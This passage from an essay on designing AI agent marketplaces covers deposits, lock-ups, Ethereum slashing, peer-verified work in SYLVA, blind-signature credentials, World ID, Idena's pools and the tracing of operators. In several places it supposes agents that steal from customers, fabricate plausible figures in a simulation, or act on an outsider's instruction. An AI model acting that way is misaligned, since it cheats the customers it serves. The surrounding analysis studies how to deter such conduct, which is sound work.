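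### What a deposit does to honest work

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent must lock up a deposit equal to a fixed share of the business it handles. An agent that steals forfeits the whole deposit. An honest agent gets it back, but bears a cost in every period because it can't use the money elsewhere.

Suppose records change very slowly, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, and locked money costs 3% a period. With no stake, the busiest agent gets 0.655 by stealing and 0.600 by staying honest, so the stake has to close a gap of 0.055. Each dollar staked costs a thief a dollar, once. It costs an honest agent 3 cents every period, which adds up to 30 cents in today's money. Each dollar staked therefore closes the gap by 70 cents, and a stake of about 8% of the agent's business is enough.

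The required stake is much larger if the calculation ignores future income. The agent can take 70% of its business now or earn a 6% fee on it, and starting again costs it 0.05. Within a single period, honesty is the better choice only if the stake is at least about 61% of its business. Gatta and colleagues suggest either calculation as a guide to setting the stake, but the results differ by a factor of nearly eight. The 8% stake is enough only for an agent that expects to stay in business, and deterring an operator who plans to switch the agent off next month would take something closer to 61%.

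A larger stake can make theft more tempting if money is expensive to lock up. Suppose that locked money costs 7.5% a period and a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today. Each dollar staked then costs an honest agent $1.50 in today's money but a thief only $1, so raising the stake makes theft more tempting to a busy agent. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the slow-moving case, this doesn't cause any honest agent to steal as long as the percentage cost of locked money stays below the fee the agent earns. The temptation rises only for agents that were still well short of stealing. If the cost is higher, honest work may become so unprofitable that a larger stake does cause theft, but they leave that case for later work.

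Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake does not make an agent that never steals work harder, and may make it work less hard. A better rating brings more business, but the agent must then lock up a larger stake, which makes each additional customer less profitable, so it has less reason to spend money on quality. If locking up money costs 3%, an 8% stake reduces the agent's 6% fee to about 5.8%, and a 61% stake reduces it to about 4.2%. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. The proof assumes that the agent is already honest at every level of reputation, so it doesn't cover agents that are still deciding whether to cheat.

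To reduce these costs, Gatta and colleagues suggest paying a return on the deposit or accepting assets that have few other uses, such as tokens that are hard to sell. Paying a return works like Becker and Stigler's interest, and a thief still loses the full deposit. Hard-to-sell tokens are a more doubtful choice because they are worth little to whoever holds them, so locking them up costs an honest agent little, but losing them also costs a thief little. If the token is the market's own, its price may also fall when news of the theft gets out, just before the market collects. A market that accepts such tokens should value them at what the thief could have sold them for.

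## Holding the deposit and deciding when it is forfeited

The $325 deposit in the running example deters the $500 theft only if the market still holds the money when it discovers the theft. An agent that can steal on Monday, withdraw its deposit on Tuesday and face its first complaint on Friday risks only its account. Markets therefore impose a lock-up period, during which they can still deduct penalties from a deposit after its owner has asked for it back.

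Let h be the share of detected thefts that the market discovers before the lock-up ends. A thief discovered later still loses its account but keeps the deposit, so theft doesn't pay when

p × (R + h × f × B) ≥ G

If the market discovers only half of the detected thefts in time, the smallest deposit that works rises from $325 to $650. At a quarter it is $1,300, and if the market discovers none in time, no deposit is large enough. The $650 figure assumes that a thief discovered late still values its account. An agent that has asked for its deposit back may be leaving anyway, in which case R is zero and the deposit has to be $625 / 0.5 = $1,250.

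A longer lock-up may be cheaper than a larger deposit. Suppose the market discovers half of these thefts within 30 days and nearly all within 90. If money earns 10% a year, an agent that trades for a year gives up about $41 in interest on a $325 deposit with a 90-day lock-up, and about $70 on a $650 deposit with a 30-day lock-up. The longer lock-up also works better against a thief who deliberately picks a theft that customers will be slow to notice.

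The market also has to decide when the lock-up starts. If a 30-day lock-up starts when an agent asks for its deposit back, an agent that asks on 1 March and keeps taking jobs can steal on 30 March, leaving the customer about a day to complain. The market should either stop giving an agent work once it asks for its deposit back or count the 30 days from its last job.

### How Ethereum takes a stake

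Ethereum relies on deposits to protect its own ledger. Validators, which are computers whose owners have each staked at least 32 ETH, take turns proposing blocks of transactions. Once in every epoch, a period of 6.4 minutes, each validator also votes on which blocks belong to the ledger. Slashing is the automatic forfeiture of all or part of a stake, and a validator incurs it by signing two messages that conflict:

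- two different blocks for the same turn;
- a double vote, meaning two different votes with the same target epoch;
- a surround vote. Every vote names a starting epoch and a target epoch, and the offence is to sign one vote whose span encloses another's, such as epochs 10 to 15 and epochs 11 to 14.

The evidence is the two signed messages. Any computer can verify both signatures and confirm that the messages conflict. The check doesn't depend on which message was right, when the validator sent them or what its owner intended.

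Ethereum's specification *Electra -- The Beacon Chain* introduced the present penalty amounts. Once a block includes the evidence, the network takes 1/4,096 of the validator's stake, or about 0.008 ETH from a stake of 32 ETH. It forces the validator out and holds the rest of the stake for at least 8,192 epochs, about 36 days. The validator also loses ETH for the votes it misses during that time. Figment, a company that runs validators for customers, puts this loss at about 0.05 ETH in its guide *Beyond the Basics*.

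Halfway through the 36 days comes another penalty, which grows with the amount of stake that the network has slashed at around the same time:

penalty = stake × 3 × S / T

Here T is the total stake in use, and S is the stake slashed within 18 days before or after this validator's slashing. The penalty can't exceed the validator's whole stake.

| Slashed within the same 36 days | Penalty on a stake of 32 ETH |
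|---|---|
| This validator alone | Less than 0.0001 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH |
| A third or more | All of it |

A lone offender loses about 0.06 ETH, or 0.2% of its stake. An attack that settles two conflicting histories of the ledger needs conflicting votes from at least a third of all stake, and the attackers lose their entire stake. Because the penalty depends on the offenders' combined stake, attackers cannot reduce it by dividing their stake among more validators.

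The reward for reporting an offence is also 1/4,096 of the offender's stake. By default it goes to the validator that puts the evidence in a block. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains that the reward is small because a large one would encourage false reports and spam. The network destroys the money it takes from offenders, so others gain little from a slashing.

Ethereum lets at most 256 ETH of stake leave per epoch, so validators may have to queue. After leaving, a validator waits another 256 epochs, about 27 hours, before it can withdraw. *Part 3* of eth2book, an online handbook to Ethereum's design, explains that this delay gives others time to detect and report an offence. With no queue, a single validator can withdraw in little more than a day, but if 33.6 million ETH were staked, a third of it would take about 194 days to leave. The short wait for a single validator works because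 evidence of an offence is public as soon as the votes are, whereas a customer may need weeks to discover bad work.

An academic paper claimed that many slashable offences on Ethereum had gone undetected. In a reply, *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, a critic reported that neither they nor others who had tried could verify this. The reply checks one alleged offence, by validator 5942, against the original blocks. People can settle such a dispute by checking whether the ledger contains two conflicting signatures.

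### Validators that have already withdrawn

A validator that has withdrawn its stake can still use its old key to sign new votes for epochs in which it was active, and it no longer has a deposit to forfeit. If enough former validators cooperate, they can write an alternative history of the ledger that branches off before they withdrew. A computer that has followed the ledger throughout has a record of their withdrawals and will reject the alternative. A computer that is new or has long been offline may not be able to tell which history is real.

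The Ethereum developer guide *Weak subjectivity* describes the defence. A client, the program that a participant uses to follow the ledger, starts from a recent checkpoint, which is a summary of the ledger's state from a source the participant trusts. It then rejects any block that conflicts with the checkpoint. Ethereum's *Electra -- Weak Subjectivity Guide* gives a formula for how old the checkpoint may be, in epochs:

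256 + 0.05 × T / d

The 256 epochs are the withdrawal delay, and d is the most stake that can enter, leave or move between validators in one epoch. The second term is the time in which 5% of the stake could turn over. With 33.6 million ETH staked, d is 512 ETH, which gives a period of 3,532 epochs, or about 16 days. After that period, an attacker could deceive a returning computer while risking too little stake. Consensys, which makes the Teku client, warns in *Weak subjectivity* that starting from outside this period is unsafe, and users must override a check to do so.

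The withdrawal delay is only 27 hours, so former validators could escape penalties well before a checkpoint expires after sixteen days. The queue limits how many can do this, because at 256 ETH per epoch less than 3% of the stake can leave in sixteen days. Celestia, another blockchain, ties the two periods together directly. *Frame by Frame*, a post on its forum, argues that each validator's lock-up must last longer than the 14 days for which computers there trust old history.

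A participant still has to get the checkpoint from someone else. They can compare several independent sources, and according to the developer guide, the remaining trust is comparable to trusting whoever wrote the client.

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will change the limits on entry and exit by setting them separately. Developers scheduled it for a test network on 15 December 2026 but gave no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

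Agent markets have a simpler version of the same problem. An agent that has withdrawn its deposit can go on signing offers with its old key, and a customer with last month's list of deposits would believe the offers were still backed. If the lock-up is 30 days and the customer's list is 10 days old, the deposit may be open to forfeiture for only another 20 days. Customers should therefore check the deposit when they agree the job.

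### Offences that signatures cannot prove

If the agent in the running example translates a contract badly, its signature proves that it delivered the translation, but not that the translation is bad. If it delivers nothing, there may be no signature, and the customer can't prove that a file never arrived. Ethereum charges validators only small amounts for missed votes, which may just be due to a broken connection.

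A market can make some of these offences provable by having agents commit to records or tests in advance. In AgentCity, the market designed by Ruan and Zhang, agents have to put a record of their work on the blockchain before anyone evaluates it, so they can't invent one afterwards. An agent could also sign a test that its work must pass. But a test covers only what somebody thought to write down, so a judge is still needed when, for example, a customer complains that a translation misses the point.

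The cheapest way to judge is to act on the same spot checks that an auditor would use to estimate p. If the market checks 5% of jobs and an agent loses its account when it fails a check, the $300 re-entry loss makes careless work cost an average of $15 a job. That is more than the agent is paid for a $10 job, so it has no reason to be careless. But if spot checks were the only way to discover a single $500 theft, deterring it would take a loss of $500 / 0.05 = $10,000. Spot checks therefore suit small, repeated offences, and do little against an agent that behaves well until it gets one large job.

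Another method is to have other agents repeat the work. *SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) describes a market where agents process an invoice in four steps: converting the currency, working out the tariff, setting aside a reserve for risk and preparing the final payment. The customer sees only whether the finished invoice passes. If it fails, at least three other agents repeat each disputed step on the exact input that the original agent signed for. An agent that worked correctly from a wrong figure is cleared because its peers get the same result. When two-thirds of the peers agree on a different answer, the contract takes 0.50 STRK (the currency of the Starknet blockchain) from the accused agent's stake of 2.0 STRK. The market also checks a random 5% to 10% of steps.

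Having peers repeat an agent's task works for an invoice because correct answers match to the cent. Ten good translations of a legal document would all differ, so a smart contract that compares their digital fingerprints would find no majority. Peers can also make the same mistake. Zhao acknowledges that after a sudden change in tariff rules, an agent that has learned the new rule can be outvoted by peers still using the old one.

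Zhao first tested the design in a simulation with 64 agents, some of which made up plausible figures. The market wrongly penalized accurate specialists 2.0% of the time, compared with 21.7% when it blamed all four agents for every failure. It also completed 83% of invoices instead of 14%. In a smaller test with live calls to a DeepSeek language model, the wrongful penalty rates were 2.0% and 13.3%, but the market completed almost all invoices either way.

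The 2.0% is weak evidence because a program stood in for the peers in both tests, and Zhao had set it to raise a false alarm on correct work 2% of the time. The gap between blaming one agent and blaming all four is a real result, but the tests don't show how often three actual peers would reach the right verdict. The peer vote ran only on a test network, where it slashed one agent in a scripted case.

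Zhao mentions delayed exits, but the 24-hour delay in the detailed description applies to changes in the contract's code. Agents can withdraw their full stake before such a change takes effect. Unless something else holds the stake, an agent could leave with it before a customer has rejected the work.

A market can instead name an arbiter, such as its own staff or a specialist whom both sides accept in advance. An arbiter can weigh evidence that no program can compare, including whether the customer's instructions were clear. But an hour of an expert's time costs more than a $10 job. If customers don't bother to bring small cases, p falls for those cases. AgentCity also leaves disputes to people, but its software can freeze suspect work without waiting for them.

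The last option is a vote among a larger group, such as other agents or holders of the market's currency. A vote spreads the power to decide, but each voter has little reason to study the case. It is also open to Sybil attacks unless votes are weighted by stake, which favours rich operators.

### How many judges must agree

Requiring more judges to agree protects innocent agents, but it also lets more thieves go. Suppose a customer notices and reports the theft four times out of five, and three judges then vote, each with an 80% chance of being right independently of the others. The last column gives the deposit that makes the $500 theft unprofitable:

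| Votes needed to convict | Thieves convicted | Innocent agents convicted | Smallest deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99% | 49% | $330 |
| Two of three | 90% | 10% | $398 |
| All three | 51% | 1% | $921 |

A market can nearly eliminate wrongful convictions and still deter theft, but honest agents must then lock up more than twice as much money as under a two-thirds rule. The extra judges help only if their errors are independent. Three copies of one language model may well make the same mistake, and if they always vote alike, the market convicts 20% of innocent agents whichever rule it uses.

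### When the market takes an honest agent's deposit

A wrongful penalty costs more as deposits grow. On the test network, SYLVA takes 25 times the standard fee for each offence. If the market wrongly penalized an honest agent on 2% of its jobs, the agent would lose half its fee income on average. It would charge more or leave, while a dishonest agent could cover the loss by cheating.

Some honest mistakes are easy to prevent. *VC Slashing Protection* describes how validator software can keep a record of everything it has signed and refuse to sign anything that conflicts with it. This doesn't weaken deterrence, because a deliberate offender can switch the protection off and would still face the penalty. But the record has to cover every machine that uses the key. If an operator runs a backup machine with the same key and a separate record, the two machines may sign conflicting votes. Copies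 of an AI agent that share a key have the same problem, because two of them may promise the same exclusive right to different customers.

Another safeguard is to let agents decline work without penalty, as SYLVA does when an agent doesn't know an answer. Suppose an agent gains 1 for a correct answer, loses 0.60 for a wrong one and gets 0.08 for declining. If its chance of being right is x, answering is worth x − 0.60 × (1 − x), which exceeds 0.08 only when x is above 42.5%. If it loses as much for declining as for a wrong answer, it does best to guess every time. Removing the option to decline raised wrongful penalties from 2.0% to 9.4% in the live test but made no real difference in the simulation. The small payment also gives agents a reason to decline everything, so the blockchain version stops paying for declining when an agent declines more than 40% of its calls.

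Ethereum allows for honest mistakes by punishing a lone offender lightly. This works because a single validator gains little from conflicting votes. An agent market can't copy the rule, because a thief working alone still gets $500 and would lose only 65 cents, which is 0.2% of a $325 deposit. Ethereum's rule also doesn't protect every honest operator, since a fault in software that many validators use can look the same as an attack.

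Stolen keys are harder to handle, because a thief's signature looks exactly like the owner's. If a market accepted theft as an excuse, cheats would claim it too. A better rule lets the owner cancel a key by public notice and holds the owner responsible only for what the key signed before then. The rule weakens deterrence very little, though an honest owner must still pay for what a thief signs before the owner notices the theft. Ethereum also pays withdrawals to an address separate from the signing key, so someone who steals only the signing key can get the validator slashed but can't take the stake.

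False accusations become profitable when the accuser receives the forfeited deposit. SYLVA pays the forfeited 0.50 STRK to the customer, to cover the failed work and the cost of repeating it. If repeating a step costs the standard fee of 0.02, those costs total at most about 0.14, which leaves the customer at least about 0.36 better off. SYLVA never pays forfeited money to the agent that plans the job, so that agent can't profit by giving bad instructions. But a customer who secretly controls two of the three peers could have an honest agent penalized and keep the difference. The contract requires independent peers, but Zhao doesn't explain how it would detect that two accounts have the same owner.

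A market can remove the temptation to make false complaints by paying customers only what they lost and destroying the rest of the forfeited deposit. The offender loses just as much, so deterrence doesn't suffer as long as victims still have a reason to complain. The market can also require a deposit from accusers, which they lose if the complaint fails, but this discourages some genuine victims too. If it reduced the chance of catching an agent that steals from 80% to 60%, the agent's deposit would have to rise from $325 to about $533.

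Judges can collude in any vote, but drawing them at random from a large pool makes it harder to bribe them in advance. An operator who controls 10% of the pool gets a majority on a panel of three about 3% of the time, and one who controls 30% does so about 22% of the time. Random selection therefore protects agents only if nobody can easily fill the pool with their own identities. Judges can also stake money, but that helps only if a later panel can overrule them.

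Appeals take time, and the market has to hold the deposit until they end. It can pause the lock-up countdown whenever someone complains, so the lock-up period needs to cover only the time it takes to discover an offence. But a rival can then tie up an honest agent's money with a baseless complaint, which is another reason to make accusers post a deposit.

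## Issuing credentials that cannot be replaced

A market needs dues and deposits because an offender can come back under another name, but both burden newcomers and small operators most. If nobody could get a second name, a ban would work without dues or deposits, and participants could still be anonymous. Friedman and Resnick call such a name a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Each person can get only one per arena, which might be a single auction site or a group of support forums that agree to act together.

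### How an issuer can sign a name it cannot see

Someone has to check that nobody gets two credentials. If the issuer kept a list of people and their pseudonyms, it could reveal who is behind each one. Friedman and Resnick avoid this with a blind signature, which they explain with an envelope and carbon paper. A player types her pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real signature. The issuer checks that she hasn't asked before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter, which she takes out and shows to other players.

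The electronic version has five steps:

1. The player already has a key pair tied to her real identity. She generates a second pair, which will be her pseudonym.
2. She disguises the new public key by multiplying it by a random factor, and signs the request with her real key.
3. The issuer verifies her signature and looks her up in its list of past requests. If she isn't there, it adds her, signs the disguised key and sends it back.
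4. She removes the random factor. This leaves the issuer's valid signature on her new public key.
5. In the market she shows the signed key, and signs her messages with the private key that matches it.

Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but an example with small numbers shows how a player can remove the disguise and keep a valid signature. In RSA, a common signature scheme, suppose the issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and dividing by 33, which leaves the original number as the remainder. The player's new key is 5 and her random factor is 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer signs the 7 and returns 28. She divides by 2 to get 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5, since 14³ is 2,744 and leaves 5. The issuer has seen only the 7, which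 a player with the key 2 and the factor 26 would also have sent, so it cannot tell which key it signed.

Because the issuer can't read what it signs, it needs a separate signing key for each arena. Otherwise a player could request one signature for each of five arenas and use all five in a single arena.

### Why cooperation returns

Players can still join without a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, but the other players defect against anyone who does. Holders of the identifier follow the mild rule with each other that works when names are permanent. They defect only against someone who broke the rule in the previous period.

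If players stay ten periods on average, a cheat gains 1 and can expect to lose 1.8, just as with permanent names. The cheat does better to keep its identifier and take the punishment than to change to an ordinary name. If it keeps the identifier, it earns −1 in the next period and then 1 in each of about nine more, or 8 in total. Under an ordinary name, it would earn nothing for the rest of its stay. Newcomers face no penalty for being new, and apart from mistakes everyone cooperates. The penalty for cheating affects rich and poor players alike, because it is lost cooperation rather than a sum of money that a rich player would barely notice.

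The punishment lasts one period. It can be this short because the identifier lets the market impose a penalty that the offender can't dodge. In the same model, a permanent ban would harm honest players who slip by accident. If players slip in 1% of periods, about 9% of honest players will slip at some point when the average stay is ten periods, and about half will when it is a hundred.

### The issuer, the clock and the lost key

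The scheme depends on the issuer refusing second requests, but a dishonest issuer can sign as many names as it likes for itself or for paying customers. Friedman and Resnick propose regular audits. An auditor could ask for the signed request behind every signature, and would become suspicious if an arena had more names than the issuer had requests. But because the signatures are blinded, nobody could tell which names were false, and the extra names wouldn't show up as long as many honest holders left theirs unused. Each arena can also have only one issuer, unless several share their lists. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the job, with the fee and turnaround time fixed in the contract, so that bidders compete away most of the monopoly profit.

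The issuer can also use timing to link people to their identifiers. If one person requests an identifier on Tuesday morning and one new identifier appears in the market that afternoon, the issuer can guess whose it is. Holders can make this harder by waiting a random length of time before using theirs.

Lost keys are harder to handle, and Friedman and Resnick don't discuss them. A player who loses her private key can no longer sign as her pseudonym, and the issuer's list shows that she has already received her one identifier. The issuer can't cancel the old identifier because it doesn't know which one is hers. If it issued replacements on a player's word, anyone with a bad record could claim to have lost a key. A player could prepare by generating a backup key at the start and having the issuer sign both public keys together as one identifier. If she lost the main key, she could use the backup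 to cancel it and name a replacement. Her record would carry over, and the issuer wouldn't need to learn her pseudonym. This doesn't help if she loses both keys.

A person could also collect several identifiers by using other people's real identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to allow this, but that expectation has not held up well.

### From paper slips to iris scans

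The protocol assumes that everyone already has a key tied to a real identity. Ford (2015), in *Let's verify real people, not real names*, describes a way to do without one. Once a year, volunteers in each town would hold a "pseudonym party" and give everyone who came a slip of paper with a random-looking number. Guests could wear masks and wouldn't have to show identification, but each would be marked with indelible ink so that they couldn't easily collect a second slip that day. The number would let its holder open one account at each participating online service. If a service closed the account, the offender couldn't get another verified one there until the next year's party. In 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed similar credentials, called personhood credentials, requiring that an issuer give each person at most one and that services be unable to link a person's pseudonyms.

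The largest scheme in use is World ID, from a project co-founded by Sam Altman that began as the cryptocurrency Worldcoin. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises to check that they have not registered before. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* reports World's own figures for July 2026: more than 39 million users, of whom over 18 million (roughly one person in 450 worldwide) had been to an Orb, and more than 475 million proofs of identity. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* also put the Orb figure at 18 million in April.

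Only the Orb check is meant to establish that a person is unique. World also offers a check of an official document and a selfie check, which it ranks lower. World opened its app for download in more than 150 countries in October, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), but the single-issue credential didn't become available in all of them because it still requires an Orb. The company behind World also announced in June that it would shrink its presence in most countries and concentrate on five, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. A market that required the credential would turn away honest people who live far from an Orb.

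Since March, World's AgentKit has let people extend the credential to AI agents. According to documentation from Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, the operator visits an Orb once, then registers the agent's wallet address in a public contract called AgentBook, which links the wallet to a verified but unnamed human. The search company Exa uses this to give each verified human a free trial of 100 requests a month (Exa's *World AgentKit*), with one counter shared by all of that person's agents (Exa's *What is AgentKit?*). An agent with no human on record can still pay.

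World also staged a sale of 500 hats, which agents found and bought for their owners. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that each verified human could buy only one hat, however many agents they created. The demonstration shows that the counting works, but it is a weak test of how the scheme would fare against people with a reason to cheat, since few would go to much trouble for a second hat.

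VeryAI scans palms instead. According to Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users*, an owner approves what an agent may do and binds the agent to themselves with a palm scan. When the agent attempts something sensitive, such as a payment, the owner gets a message and has to scan again. The company calls the result an "unbreakable chain of accountability", but it has published no user numbers or independent tests to support this. Repeated scans would make a stolen or purchased credential much less useful, but they would also interrupt the owner each time.

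### How verified people became puppets at Idena

The best evidence on what happens to "one person, one account" when money is involved comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that aimed to give each human one vote and an equal share of the rewards. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman followed its public records until May 2022 in *Compressed to 0* (2024). Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its currency, though the results do not favor the project or its original design.

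Idena verified people without biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles that computers of the time couldn't solve. Hardly anyone could keep up more than one account, because every account's puzzles had to be solved in the same two minutes. Douceur had said that such tests must be simultaneous. To discourage people from selling accounts, Idena locked up 20% of each account's earnings. Whoever held the key could withdraw this stake at any time, which also destroyed the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked the seller keeping a copy of the key and withdrawing the stake after the sale.

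Ohlhaver and colleagues report that these defences kept bots out and trade in accounts low. Then some accounts started to send all their earnings to the same address at the same time, which suggested that one person held their keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who received local currency for solving the puzzles. An Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part.

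Operators profited from differences in wages. A session took at most half an hour and usually earned $2 to $14, while half an hour of work at Indonesia's median wage cost 36 cents. Ohlhaver and colleagues call the operators puppeteers because many participants either never had their own key or didn't know what it was for. Idena's warnings on the puzzle pages had little effect.

In March 2021 Idena decided to bring the pools into the open. Accounts could now formally join a pool, which saved its operator the cost of running a separate computer for each one, but the whole pool had a single vote. Accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022, while pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%. By then the shares were:

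| May 2022 | Accounts | Rewards | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. All 31 showed signs that someone other than the participants had the keys, such as dozens of accounts acting within moments of each other. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, which left 23 operators. These controlled about 40% of all accounts and 48% of the rewards, and the three largest controlled 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

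It's less certain how many of the people were puppets. Someone might reasonably give their key to a trusted friend who handles the technical chores, and the ledger would look the same. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that most did not, partly because nobody advertised such a service or complained about a bad one, and because the known operators worked in countries where a cheated participant could hardly sue. The lack of advertisements and complaints is only limited evidence. But the 40% excludes 84 middle-sized pools, many of which had similar withdrawal patterns, so it could be too low as easily as too high.

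Idena is a discouraging example for a market that relies on bans. An operator with 500 recruits who loses one account to a ban still has 499 and can replace the lost one for the price of another recruit. Giving each pool one vote limited the operators' political power, but it abandoned "one person, one vote" and did not stop operators from collecting rewards.

### What a credential costs on the black market

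World has had trouble with outright sales. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 press reports that sellers on Chinese social media were offering World credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was at one point $30. The reports are three years old and don't show how many credentials changed hands. World has since added ways to replace keys, and it could ask holders to scan their face again periodically. Checking that the right human is present stops a sale, but it doesn't stop someone from paying that human to be present. At Idena, puppeteers appeared after regular checks of this kind were already in place.

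In the running example, suppose customers trust any account with a single-issue credential and give it paid work from the first day. If thieves can buy credentials on the black market for $30, the credential acts as a $30 entry fee. The re-entry loss is then $30, the expected loss is $24, and a $500 theft is profitable.

The price of using someone else's credential is low because most people have no use for their own in any particular arena. Suppose a freelancer who lives off an agent market would lose $10,000 if the market caught a thief using her credential, and the chance of that is 80%. She should ask for at least $8,000 to lend it. Someone who never planned to use the market loses nothing and might accept $2. A broader arena would raise the price, because a credential that also opened a person's bank account and email would be worth protecting. But one wrong verdict would then shut an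 innocent person out of all of these.

Cheap credentials also shift the punishment from the buyer to the seller. If someone in Kenya sells a credential for $30 and the buyer steals with it, the seller is banned and may not find out until they try to use the market years later.

### Buying a good name

Established accounts are worth more than bare credentials because they come with a record. Friedman and Resnick summarise a 1999 model by Tadelis in which more skilled sellers pass their names on to less skilled ones. This trade makes a good name less informative to customers, but doesn't make it worthless. Performance in the model depends on skill, not choice, so it doesn't cover a buyer who wants the name in order to steal. In a second model by Tadelis, from 2000, trade in names can encourage good behaviour. A seller who is about to leave has no future income to protect, but may still behave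 well if it can sell its name.

Both effects show up in the running example. A buyer of an established account saves 30 unpaid jobs, so the account is worth about $300. An honest agent about to retire can sell its account for that much, so it has $300 to lose where it would otherwise have nothing. But a thief can also buy the account. It pays $300, steals $500, and one time in five escapes with an account it can resell for $300, which adds $60 on average. Its average profit is $260, the same as if it had done the 30 jobs itself, but without the wait.

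The ERC-8004 registries make this trade safer for buyers than it was on Idena. Once an agent's token is transferred, the old owner's key no longer controls it. Xiong and colleagues explain that the contract also clears the agent's payment address on transfer, so customers don't keep paying the previous owner.

Making the tokens non-transferable would also block legitimate transfers. Most of the transfers that Xiong and colleagues could explain came from platforms that register agents and then pass the tokens on. Execution Market, for example, had handed 125 of its 194 tokens to 40 addresses. These platforms could register the agent at the customer's address from the start, but other cases have no easy fix. An owner who suspects that someone has stolen a key needs to move the agent to a new wallet, and a firm that buys another firm will want to take over its agents.

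A non-transferable token also doesn't prevent the sale of the key that controls it. The buyer has to worry that the seller kept a copy of the key, as at Idena, which lowers the price. But if a contract holds the token, the owner may be able to hand over control of the contract without moving the token. Xiong and colleagues found one project, UniAgent, that holds 1,243 agent identities in a shared contract. A market that forbids transfers may therefore push them to where customers can't see them. It would probably do better to allow transfers, publish the date of each one, and treat the agent as a newcomer from then on unless the old owner stays liable for it. A stolen record would then be worth little, though an honest agent that retires would also get less for its name.

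### How long a ban should last

A single-issue credential makes a mistaken ban far more costly than it is when names are cheap, because the banned agent can't start again. The three-judge majority panel convicts about one innocent agent in ten. With a $398 deposit, a wrongly convicted agent loses the deposit and the $300 cost of starting again, or about $700. With a permanent ban and 1,000 more jobs ahead of it, it loses $10,000.

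Deterrence doesn't require a permanent ban. A caught thief has to lose $625, the income from 63 jobs, so a 63-job suspension is enough. A permanent ban is 16 times as severe for an agent with 1,000 jobs ahead. It is too weak for an agent with only 20 jobs left, who would lose at most $200 and would need to post a deposit as well.

Ford's yearly tokens end every ban automatically, which helps people whom a service has wrongly excluded, but agents can predict the date. If an agent earns $10 a day and can steal $500 with an 80% chance of being caught, the theft is profitable only in the last 62 days of each year. A market would do better if every suspension ran for a fixed time, even across a renewal. It would then have to recognise the offender's next token, which it can't do if tokens are paper slips with random numbers. Cryptography could in principle let holders prove that their last pseudonym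 isn't suspended without revealing it.

Appeals matter more when holders can't replace their credentials. An accused holder can appeal without revealing who they are by signing with their pseudonym's key. During the appeal, the market could let the agent keep taking small jobs, which limits both the harm it can do and its losses if the accusation is false. The market's ban should also leave the credential valid. If the issuer cancelled it, one market's mistake would shut the holder out of every other market that requires the credential.

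The breadth of the arena an identifier covers determines the balance between accountability and privacy. Friedman and Resnick give the example of someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys and has good reason to want two names. With one identifier for all online selling, customers of either shop could find the other. AgentKit raises the same issue. Exa counts requests by an anonymous number that AgentBook assigns to each human. If other services see the same number, they can combine what they know about that person's agents, even without knowing the person's name.

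People cannot change their irises if their biometric data leaks. World stores a code computed from each iris scan, and keeps the scan itself only if the person opts in. According to its white paper, determined attackers may fool its Orb scanner. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that an attacker with someone else's iris data might then try to have that person's credential reissued. World has met resistance from regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea.

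### One person and a thousand agents

With one credential for each human, a market can limit what each person gets, however many agents they run. Exa limits free requests this way, and a market could do the same for votes, reviews or places in a queue for newcomers. If one of a person's agents steals, the market can also suspend all the others, which it couldn't do when their accounts were unconnected. In the running example, the market would suspend all 20 copies, and the operator would lose 20 incomes instead of one.

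A credential that cannot be replaced doesn't limit how many agents a person runs or how much they can take at once. VeryAI's own chief executive says a single person can now deploy thousands of agents. If all of them have been earning, a suspension costs the operator proportionally more. But an operator with one agent that expects to earn another $10,000 could start 100 copies for one evening. If each steals $500, the operator takes $50,000, five times what a permanent ban would cost. To prevent this, the market also has to track money per person and cap the total that all of a person's agents can reach at any moment.

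The credential also doesn't show that the human wanted what the agent did. If a fault or an outsider's instruction caused the theft, a ban takes away the only credential of somebody who may have done nothing wrong except choose bad software. Credentials are issued to individuals, but many agents belong to companies. A firm with 500 employees could have 500 credentials behind its agents, and if it registers as a firm instead, its owners may be able to get a new credential by forming another firm.

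## Tracing an agent to the person or company that runs it

A market can ban the holder of a single-issue credential without knowing who that is. To collect a fine or sue for damages, someone has to learn the operator's name and find money the operator still has. In the running example, a $625 fine makes the $500 theft unprofitable only if someone can do both.

### From a signature to a name

Tracing an agent takes four steps:

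1. The agent presents a credential, a short file that contains its public key and an issuer's signature. The customer sends it a random number, and the agent signs the number with its private key. This proves that it holds the key and hasn't just copied somebody else's file.
2. The credential identifies the operator. It may give the name openly, or carry it in encrypted form so that only the issuer or a court can read it.
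3. The customer checks the issuer's signature and looks in a registry to see whether the issuer has cancelled the credential. The name is only worth something if the issuer checked that the operator exists.
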